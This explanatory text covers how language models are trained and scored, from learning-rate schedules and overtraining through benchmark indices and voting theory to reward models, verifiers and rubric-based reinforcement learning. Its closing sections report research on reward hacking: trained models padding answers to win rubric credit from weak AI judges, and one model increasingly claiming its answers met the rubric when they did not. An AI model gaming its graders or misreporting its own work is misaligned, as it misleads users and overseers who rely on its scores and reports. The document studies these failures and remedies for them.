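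Several developers have recently used a more flexible schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and then falls. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA planned to train on 20 trillion tokens and lowered the rate over the last 5 trillion. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a decline over the last 30% of training. It also notes that developers can finish training one saved copy of the model, or *checkpoint*, from the constant phase several times with different mixtures of data. The schedule also lets developers put off deciding when to stop, as long as they leave enough budget for the final decline.

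### What if the text runs out?

Early stopping becomes important again when developers have more computing power than fresh text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while text on the web grows by only 3%. To simulate a shortage, they trained models on repeated passes over just 200 million tokens. Repetition helped at first, but the validation loss rose after too many epochs.

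*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a 100-epoch run in which the validation loss was lowest at epoch 16 and rose for the rest of the run. A patience rule would have saved most of the computing time.

The extra computing power can also be used to train larger models, or several models. Kim and colleagues strengthened *weight decay*, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, to as much as 30 times the usual level. Performance then kept improving as models grew, although the best number of epochs was still only 8 or 16. Combining the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) also finds that stopping at the right time and combining models start to matter once the model is comparable in size to the dataset.

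### Can a model train for too long while its loss is still falling?

After pretraining, developers usually *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to follow instructions. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case where a better pretrained model did not give a better fine-tuned one. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters.

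Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. It performed about as well as a version pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining brought no lasting benefit for this use. Springer and colleagues call this effect *catastrophic overtraining*.

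They attribute this to models becoming more sensitive to parameter changes as pretraining continues. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of small models, the models with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict text. Early in training, a model improves faster than its sensitivity grows. Later, its sensitivity grows faster than it improves, so the same disturbance leaves a longer-trained model performing worse than a shorter-trained one.

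A simplified mathematical model shows how this can happen. The network learns the strongest patterns in its data first and weaker ones later. Learning a pattern of strength σ reduces the loss by σ². But if noise of variance γ² is later added to the weights, having learned the pattern adds at least 2dγ²σ to the loss, where d is the number of dimensions. Learning the pattern therefore increases the loss overall when σ is less than 2dγ². If the noise is large enough, continued training eventually learns patterns below this threshold.

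Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, when it was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the effect began at 2,500 in OLMo-1B. The larger model may be more robust, or it may not have been trained for long enough. Since many recent models are trained on a few hundred tokens per active parameter, the OLMo-1B result is weak evidence that they have already passed their best stopping point.

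### Is the length of training to blame?

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, offer a different explanation, attributing the problem to the declining learning rate as well as the number of tokens. They measured how much models' predictions changed after small random changes to their parameters. In two models trained with a long phase of constant learning rate, this sensitivity stayed flat until the learning rate began to fall, then rose sharply. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, the amount of ability lost in fine-tuning jumped at the same time.

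This explanation fits OLMo-1B, because its later checkpoints also had lower learning rates. Springer and colleagues had anticipated the problem and trained separate small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, whose learning rate always fell to zero. Longer training still made these models more sensitive. This is evidence that the falling learning rate is not the whole explanation, though a longer run also spends more steps at a low learning rate. Rofin and colleagues worked mostly with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and say they cannot strictly claim to have shown causation.

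If they are right, developers can keep training runs long and change how the runs end. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for leaving out learning rate decay altogether, and its tests include billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion tokens. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) finds that stronger weight decay in pretraining leads to better results after fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues also recommend fine-tuning with the smallest learning rate that still teaches the new task well. Springer and colleagues had found that a smaller learning rate can reduce the damage but sometimes worsens performance on the new task.

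In Roberts and colleagues' experiments with small models, fine-tuning somewhat reduced the ideal amount of pretraining, but that amount stayed well above the Chinchilla recommendation when the models could make repeated attempts. Long pretraining can therefore be worthwhile even if it makes a model harder to adapt, because the model takes little compute to run.

A falling loss shows that a model is getting better at predicting text. It leaves out much of what people want from the model and does not show when the model will be best for a later use. Developers can test this more directly by fine-tuning several checkpoints and comparing the results, but different uses may favour different checkpoints. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving its score on that task but worsened its results on some general tests. NVIDIA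 faced a similar choice at the end of pretraining Nemotron 3 Ultra, where the loss could not determine the right balance between knowledge, mathematics and code. It merged checkpoints in different ways, compared the many resulting candidates, and selected one that balanced the three.

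## Can one number score a system that does many tasks?

Suppose a developer saves three checkpoints during a training run and tests each on coding and on giving advice, with scores out of 100:

| Checkpoint | Coding | Advice | Average with equal weights | Average with 80% on coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 60 | 55 | 52 |
| Second | 60 | 65 | 62.5 | 61 |
| Third | 70 | 50 | 60 | 66 |

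With equal weights, the second checkpoint scores highest. A rule that stops training when the score first falls would end the run at the third checkpoint and return the second. With 80% of the weight on coding, the score is still rising at the third checkpoint, so training would continue. The second and third checkpoints score the same when coding has 60% of the weight. More accurate testing would not determine which weight is right.

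The second checkpoint beats the first on both tests, so it has the higher average under any weights. The second and third are each better on one test, so their order depends on the weights. A weighted average can also exclude a balanced candidate. No choice of weights would put a fourth checkpoint with 64 on coding and 57 on advice first, even though none of the others would beat it on both tests. A developer who required at least 62 on coding and 55 on advice, instead of using an average, would pick it.

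Developers who take a plain average of their tests are still choosing weights. If they have four similar coding tests and one advice test, coding gets 80% of the weight. Tests with the same weight can also contribute very different amounts to a gain in the average. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (Marfinetz, 2025) used an evolutionary algorithm to search for better *optimisers*, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. The fitness was a plain average over three image-recognition datasets. The winner scored 0.895, compared with 0.872 for Adam, a standard optimiser. About three-quarters of that gain came from the dataset where Adam had been weakest.

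### Weighting tasks by simplicity

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a score that does not depend on anyone's list of tasks. They define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π

- μ is an environment, such as a game, that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1.
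- V_μ^π is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. If coding and advice were two such environments, and the shortest program for coding were two bits shorter than the one for advice, coding would get four times the weight. This 80:20 split favours the third checkpoint.

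Nobody can calculate this score exactly. Finding a 500-bit program for an environment shows that K is at most 500, but no general method can rule out a shorter program, because some of the shorter candidates may run forever and there is no general way to tell which ones. Legg and Joel Veness later estimated the score for simple agents by sampling random programs in a very small programming language.

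The choice of language, or *reference machine*, also matters. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program can translate one language into the other. That constant is harmless in many parts of the theory, but here a difference of c bits changes a weight by a factor of 2^c. In a language where the coding and advice programs were equally long, the weights would be equal and the second checkpoint would score higher. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that, for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine brings its score as close as you like to the maximum.

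Even with a natural choice of machine, the weights reflect how simple a task is, not how important it is. A toy game that takes 100 bits to describe would count 2⁹⁰⁰ times as much as a job that takes 1,000 bits.

### No free lunch

At the opposite extreme, every possible problem could count equally. David Wolpert and William Macready studied this case in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). Take a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A problem is any function f that gives each candidate one of those scores. A search algorithm tests m different candidates, and may use the scores so far to choose the next one. If d is the list of scores it sees, then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

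Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum covers all possible functions. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores seen therefore has the same average for both algorithms.

For example, if three candidates can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible problems. Whichever candidate an algorithm tests first scores 1 in four of them, and whichever it tests second scores 1 in two of the other four. Every algorithm therefore finds a 1 within two tests in exactly six of the eight problems.

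This is consistent with a simple evolutionary algorithm finding a string of 20 ones far faster than random drawing does, because that search is only one of many possible problems. There are 21^1,048,576 ways to give each 20-bit string a score from 0 to 20, and in almost all of them the scores have no pattern. Fewer than 1% have a description even ten bits shorter than a full list of the scores. In a typical one, a string's score gives no information about the scores of similar strings, so an algorithm has no pattern to exploit.

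Chris Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley showed in 2001 that the theorem holds for a set of equally weighted problems only if shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another problem in the set. Real problems tend to have patterns, and shuffling the scores of the 20-bit strings would destroy the pattern that makes the search fast. The theorem shows that an algorithm can beat random search only if it suits the problems it is used on, but it does not rule out an algorithm that suits most of the problems people care about.

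### Efficiency instead of skill

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a skill score is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can reach a high score on almost any single task with enough training examples or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks. Roughly, each task contributes the value of the skill, multiplied by how far the system had to generalise and divided by its prior knowledge plus its experience. If two systems with the same starting knowledge both reach 70 on coding, one after 1,000 examples and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent on this measure.

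Chollet's definition still depends on weights, since someone has to choose the range of tasks and the value of skill at each. Its exact terms also use program length, so they can't be computed either. As a practical substitute, he created a series of puzzle tests called ARC, in which the solver must work out a new rule from very little information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the third version. That score alone doesn't show how efficient the model is in Chollet's sense, because it doesn't account for the model's training experience.

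Learning efficiency may also be the wrong objective for a product. Someone who needs a document translated cares how good the translation is, not how many examples the model needed to learn the language.

### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, builds the choice of tasks into the definition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes a relation between an agent A and four other things: a family of tasks, a distribution μ that gives the probability of each task, a performance measure Π, and a budget B of time, computing power and other resources. The agent has to satisfy nine axioms. The first, breadth, requires that for a task τ drawn from μ,

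P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

For example, if θ is 0.6 and δ is 5%, the agent must score at least 0.6 on 95% of the tasks, weighted by probability. The other axioms concern learning within a task, benefiting from earlier tasks, combining skills, coping with small changes, pursuing goals, using tools, judging one's own chances of success, and respecting constraints.

Majumdar's first theorem is that an agent can be general under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof compares a distribution containing only a task the agent does well with one containing only a task it does badly. The result is unsurprising, but it means that a claim of generality is incomplete until someone names the tasks.

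Another theorem shows that the lowest average score any distribution over a finite list of tasks can give is the score on the worst task. By this measure the three checkpoints score 50, 60 and 50, so the second is best, and no one has to choose weights. But if every checkpoint failed the same task, they would all score the same.

Two of the theorems are stronger than their proofs justify. According to the fragility theorem, if an agent fails at least one task, an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make it fail the breadth axiom. But the proof needs a change larger than the tolerated failure rate δ. Suppose δ is 5% and the agent fails 2% of tasks. Shifting 6% of the probability to a task it fails would make it fail the axiom, but shifting only 1% would raise its failure rate to about 3%, which is still within the tolerance. The proof of the robustness theorem works only if δ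 is zero.

Majumdar also gives a useful bound on the error from scoring an agent on the tasks it practised on. If an agent adapts to n tasks drawn from μ, its expected average score on those tasks differs from its expected average score under μ by at most √(2I/n), where I measures how much information about the practice tasks the adapted agent contains. With I = 50 and n = 10,000, the gap is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Majumdar concludes that a small I makes the evidence of transfer less reliable, but under this inequality a smaller I lowers the maximum gap, which makes the evidence more reliable.

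The last main result is that no program can take the description of any agent and always decide correctly whether it satisfies the definition. This relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns programs that may run forever. Majumdar's agents have limited budgets, so with a finite list of tasks a tester could run the agent on each one until the budget ran out. Even where the theorem applies, it may still be possible to make a sound judgement about a particular agent. Once people agree on a distribution of tasks, they can estimate a system's failure rate by random sampling. If the true rate is 2%, a sample of 1,000 tasks would give a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish that rate from 5%.

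### Letting the agent choose its goals

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, suggests that the search for a single objective that accounts for all intelligence may be misguided. People invent goals all the time. In an experiment he cites, young children told to fetch a pencil from a wall mostly took one within easy reach, while children told to play preferred pencils they had to jump for.

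Gershman proposes a *subjective function*, a rule by which an agent chooses its goals according to its own current state. His main example is expected prediction error:

U = V − V̂

V is the future reward the agent would collect by pursuing a goal, with later rewards counting for less, and V̂ is the agent's current estimate of V. Suppose an agent expects 0.2 from attempting a maze but would actually get 0.7. The maze then scores 0.5. As the agent learns the route, its estimate rises to 0.7 and the score falls to zero, so it moves on. An impossible maze also scores zero if the agent expects nothing from it. The formula therefore works as a stopping criterion for each goal, but learning as a whole has no fixed end.

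An agent like this might learn a wide range of skills, but a coding assistant should not lose interest in the work it does reliably. Gershman also considers αV + (1 − α)U, which keeps some of the ordinary reward, but then someone has to choose the weight α. When an agent's estimates are too optimistic, its expected prediction error is negative, so it tends to avoid information that would correct them. Gershman notes that people often do the same, which supports the formula as psychology but not as a design for an assistant. He says the framework is not yet a fully worked-out practical algorithm.

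### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

People who compare AI models usually settle the weights by judgement. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Version 5 combines nine tests:

| Category | Test | Weight | Task and scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Business projects; AI judges apply rubrics and compare pairs of submissions |
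| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Work across several business apps; share of objectives met, or zero for breaking a guardrail |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Questions about long documents; an answer must meet every criterion |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes to open-source software; tests and an AI judge |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Tasks on a computer's command line; pass or fail |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Research tasks on the command line; pass or fail |
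| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Physics problems; automatic grading |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Factual questions; 10% for accuracy and 5% for not guessing wrongly |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 difficult questions; an AI checks the answers |

Scoring each test also requires choosing how to combine its results. GDP.pdf has about 13 criteria per task. If a model had to meet every criterion to pass a task, and met each one independently 90% of the time, it would pass about 25% of the tasks. At 95%, it would pass about 51%. With partial credit, the same improvement would raise the score by only five points.

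AA-Briefcase uses Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons. To convert a rating into a test score, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. An extra 100 Elo points therefore add 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 would double this effect without changing the benchmark's stated weight.

As of mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index with a score of 65. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, five points above GPT-6 Astra and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (59).

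Changing the tests in an index can change how it ranks the same models. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Within days, the firm replaced one test and moved to a harder version of another, which together made up 15% of the index, and then reported a tie at 53. GPT-6 Astra led by 59.1% to 52.0% on the harder test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was worth 0.7 points on the index. Changing the grader can also affect scores. In August, Artificial Analysis made changes that included a new AI grader, and although most models moved by less than a point, one gained 2.7.

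Such revisions make sense because a test that the best models have nearly mastered no longer separates them, and developers can train for a public test. In October, Artificial Analysis announced that 60% of version 5 relied on private questions or answers, up from 45% in the version with the tie. But a developer who used the index as a fitness function would be optimizing for a measure that changed several times in one autumn.

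A total can also hide large differences. Raschka cites Mistral Large 4, which scored 26.0 overall but 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science. Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular professions, weighted by how often each capability appears in that field's tasks. When Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 overall, Fable led by 58 to 52 in medicine but only 56 to 55 in finance and accounting.

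Weighting tasks by frequency is debatable. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of leading models should concentrate on the work where those models will have the most impact. Its benchmark includes chip design and quantitative trading and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on this benchmark, not Fable 5.2.

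### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI avoids setting weights by hand. Its Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on one scale. The expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If a is 0.2, a model with a capability of 160 should get 88% on a benchmark of difficulty 150 and 27% on one of difficulty 165. A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known results. Models don't all need to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to link them. Epoch AI requires at least four results per model, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

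People still choose which benchmarks to include, and Epoch AI used 41 as of June 2026. The formula also assumes that a more capable model has a higher expected score on every benchmark. No pair of capability values could therefore reproduce the scores of the second and third checkpoints, because one is better at coding and the other at advice. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their field.

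Separate indices for mathematics and software show some of what the single number leaves out. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed 164 to 167 in software. The two-point overall lead is also small compared with the uncertainty. Epoch AI lists what appear to be lower and upper bounds of 153.5 and 163.9 for Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 156.3. However, errors that affect two models alike would partly cancel out in a comparison.

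A high rank on this scale also doesn't mean a model can do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of the index's top two models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

### Benchmarks as elections

Another way to avoid weighting raw scores is to use only the order of the models on each test. Tests then act like voters and models like candidates, and the problems of voting theory appear. Suppose three models, X, Y and Z, finish in these orders:

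| Task | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | X | Y | Z |
| Advice | Y | Z | X |
| Translation | Z | X | Y |

Model X beats model Y on two of the three tasks, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. So whichever model is ranked first, another model beats it on two of the three tasks.

Giving points by rank always produces totals, but adding a model can change the order of the others. Suppose X beats Y on three tests, Y beats X on two, and on each test a model gets one point for every model it beats. X leads by three points to two. Now add Z, which comes last on the first three tests and second, behind Y and ahead of X, on the other two. Y now leads by seven points to six, although neither model has changed and X still beats Y on three tests.

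The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can meet three conditions unless it lets a single voter decide everything. The rule must always produce a consistent overall order, put X above Y whenever every voter does, and compare X and Y only by how voters rank those two. In a benchmark, where the tests are the voters and the models are the candidates, a rule that met all three conditions would rank the models by one test and ignore the rest.

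Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, because they use the size of the differences as well as the order. But averages depend on the scale of each test, as with the Elo conversion in AA-Briefcase. Adding a task also changes the averages, and can change the ranking. If translation is added and the three checkpoints score 55, 50 and 70 on it, their equal-weight averages become 55, 58.3 and 63.3, and the third overtakes the second.

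In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt tested how common this instability is in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. They measured how much each benchmark's ranking shifted after changes that should be irrelevant. The more the model rankings differed between a benchmark's tasks, the less stable its overall ranking was. This is a particular problem for general-purpose systems, because their benchmarks have to include very different tasks.

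## What are general-purpose models trained on where no answer can be checked?

Developers can use a benchmark average to compare finished models, but during training they need a score for every piece of text that a model predicts or writes. The way they calculate that score changes from one stage of training to the next. A typical assistant first learns to predict text, then to give answers that people prefer, to get checkable problems right, and increasingly to satisfy written criteria applied by another AI model. The order of the later stages varies, and some developers combine them.

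### Predicting the next token

The objective in pretraining is *next-token cross-entropy*. For each token in the training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, and training lowers the average. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, its average loss is (0.69 + 1.61 + 0.22) / 3 = 0.84. Adding up the logarithms also gives the log-probability of a whole passage x after a context c:

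log P(x | c) = Σ_t log P(x_t | c, x_<t)

Here x_t is the token at position t, and x_<t is everything in the passage before it.

Predicting text covers a huge range of subjects, because knowing some chemistry helps a model predict a chemistry textbook. Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, call it "a most universal and abstract task".

Cross-entropy measures how well the model predicts what people wrote, whether or not the text is true or useful. If many web pages repeat a false remedy, predicting the remedy lowers the loss. The objective also doesn't train a model to answer questions. After a question about headaches, a likely continuation might be five more questions about headaches. A raw model may still contain relevant knowledge. As Hongler and colleagues explain, one can compare the probability the model assigns to a claim after the words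 "The following statement is true" with the probability after "The following statement is false".

Developers often continue training with the same loss on example conversations. This teaches the model what an assistant's answer looks like, but the loss depends on matching the example word for word, so an equally good answer in different words would score badly.

### Predicting which answer people prefer

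People often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers can therefore collect many such choices and train a *reward model* to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and the usual formula turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If answer a has a reward of 2 and answer b has a reward of 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer answer a 73% of the time. If the rewards differed by 2, it would predict 88%. Training adjusts the rewards so that the reward model assigns higher probabilities to the choices people made. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model on new questions, using rewards from the reward model.

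The formula uses only the differences in reward between answers to the same question. Adding ten to the reward of every answer to a question would leave the predictions unchanged, so the choices alone don't show whether a reward of 2 on a medical question is better than a reward of 1 on a legal one. The reward also leaves out people's reasons for choosing an answer. Someone who can't tell whether a claim about a drug is true may choose the answer that sounds more confident, and the reward model will learn to favour confidence.

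### The KL penalty

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. The trained model π then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The *KL divergence* is a number for how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over answers y that π gives to question x

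Suppose the starting model gives each of two answers half the time. If training changes this to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. If the trained model always gives the same answer, the divergence is 0.69, and if training changes nothing, it is zero. The penalty measures only the amount of change, so it is the same for an improvement as for an equally large change for the worse.

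The number β sets how large the penalty is for moving away from π₀. The best possible π gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r/β). Suppose there are only two possible answers, with rewards of 2 and 1 and equal starting probabilities. The higher-scoring answer then gets 73% of the probability when β is 1, and more than 99.9% when β is 0.1.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this formula to study which errors in a reward do the most damage. Suppose the starting model's answers have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The trained model will then draw about 63% of its answers from the top tenth by reward and less than 1% from the bottom half. Ranking two bad answers in the wrong order therefore hardly matters, but errors among the top-scoring answers have a large effect. Those errors are also the hardest to avoid, because the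 data from the starting model contains few excellent answers.

### Checking the final answer

For some tasks, developers can replace the reward model with a verifier. The *verifiable reward* is 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Developers don't have to model human taste to use it. It suits mathematics and code, which score well on Wei's five properties.

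GRPO, a common training method, samples a group of answers to the same question. Each answer gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get about +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes the right ones more likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

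Verifiers also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these errors. In one study, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of reference answers rewritten in equivalent forms, such as 0.5 for 1/2. Software tests more often err by accepting wrong answers. In another study, which sampled tasks from a popular software benchmark, an attacker found code known to be incorrect that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks.

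Even a perfect check of the final answer gives full reward to flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Most requests also have no reference answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real language model use is open-ended, including advice, explanations and creative writing.

### Scoring an answer against a rubric

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria that a judge can assess independently and reproducibly. The paper says rubrics spread because preference scores gave little indication of why an answer was good, and verifiable rewards did not cover open-ended tasks. Meanwhile, models such as GPT-4 had become capable enough to act as judges.

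In the simplest version, an AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the total weight of those criteria divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Suppose someone asks, "I take lisinopril for high blood pressure. Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" A short answer advises against ibuprofen because it can raise blood pressure, suggests paracetamol, and says when to get urgent help. A padded 900-word answer includes a history of painkillers and wrongly claims that taking ibuprofen with food stops it from raising blood pressure.

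| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests paracetamol as an alternative | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions the risk to the kidneys | 2 | No | Yes |
| Says that a sudden, severe headache needs urgent care | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | 8 | **6/8 = 0.75** | **8/8 = 1.00** |

The padded answer wins even though the judge applied every criterion correctly, because the rubric doesn't penalize length or false statements. The rubric's author could add a criterion with a weight of −4 for false safety claims, which would cut the padded answer's score to (8 − 4)/8 = 0.5. But this works only if the author foresees the problem and the judge notices that the claim is false.

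### Do models learn to pad their answers?

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical and science questions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel models rejected.

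With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. The weak judge often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, implied something without stating it, or only mentioned the right topic.

However, the strong judge did not solve the padding problem. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria about whether something was present in the answer. After training, the answers were longer and made more claims. They were more complete but less concise and less accurate. The judges without a rubric were also AI models, so their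 preference does not prove that the answers were worse, but the drop in accuracy is a good reason to trust that preference here.

A model can also learn to praise its own work. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the explanation the question asked for. The judge could still give these answers high scores. The researchers regraded the answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each content criterion.

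Another remedy is to stop minor points from making up for a serious omission. In the ibuprofen example, an answer that leaves out the blood pressure warning but meets the other three criteria scores 5/8, while one that gives only the warning scores 3/8. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) marks some criteria as essential and sets the whole score to zero if an answer fails one. It also treats checkability as a property of each criterion, not of the whole task. If a criterion asks for a particular number, a model extracts the number from the answer without seeing the correct value, and a program compares the two. An AI judge scores the other criteria.

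In a test on questions about images, a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than with verifiable rewards alone, depending on the training data. Making the blood pressure warning essential would still not penalise the padded answer, because that answer includes the warning.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Training with an AI judge could improve a model even if the judge is no stronger than the model, provided the model can recognise better answers than it usually writes. Motwani and colleagues define this *generation–verification gap* precisely. Let G be the average quality of a single answer from a model, and V(N) the average quality of the answer it picks from N of its own attempts. The model has a gap if V(N) − G is above zero for some N.

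In one experiment, a model wrote several short stories for each prompt, compared every pair, and picked the one that won most often. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then compared the chosen stories with ordinary ones. It rated the chosen stories better more than half the time, even when the first model had written only two per prompt. The advantage grew with more stories per prompt, and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. These results depend on GPT-5.2's judgments, which were the only measure of quality.

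A gap alone doesn't make training work for long. With a fixed rubric, the training reward kept climbing, but story quality levelled off within a few hundred steps. When Motwani and colleagues trained models on one criterion at a time, performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked around step 100 and then fell.

Rubric Curriculum RL adds a new criterion for judging stories every 100 training steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half. A frozen copy of the original model compares the stories in pairs, and each story's reward under a criterion is the share of the other stories it beats. If a story beats five of the seven others on the newest criterion and two of the seven on each older one, its total reward is 0.5 · 5/7 + 0.5 · 2/7 = 0.5.

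With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model kept improving past 1,000 steps. GPT-5.2 chose its stories over the original model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed rubric. Three professional annotators, who each compared 500 pairs, preferred them 70.5% of the time. The win rate over the untrained model rose with model size, from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion.

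The human comparison shows that training improved the stories, but it doesn't show that adding criteria gradually was the reason. Comparing pairs of stories without the gradual schedule already gave a win rate of 69.6%. The schedule made more difference on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with expert-curated rubrics. The HealthBench score rose by 8.3% with a fixed rubric and ordinary scores, 13.4% with the gradual schedule and ordinary scores, and 14.6% with the full method. Motwani and colleagues suggest that comparing pairs adds less here because health criteria are easier to score directly.

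A KL penalty was a poor substitute for changing the criteria. Adding one to the full method cut the win rate on stories from 73.9% to 50.5%, so the trained model was hardly better than the original.

### Writing sharper rubrics

Another approach is to improve the rubric before training begins. Suppose two answers to the ibuprofen question both score 8/8, but only one includes a question about whether the person also takes a diuretic, which would increase the risk to the kidneys. Adding a criterion for that question would give the more thorough answer a higher score.

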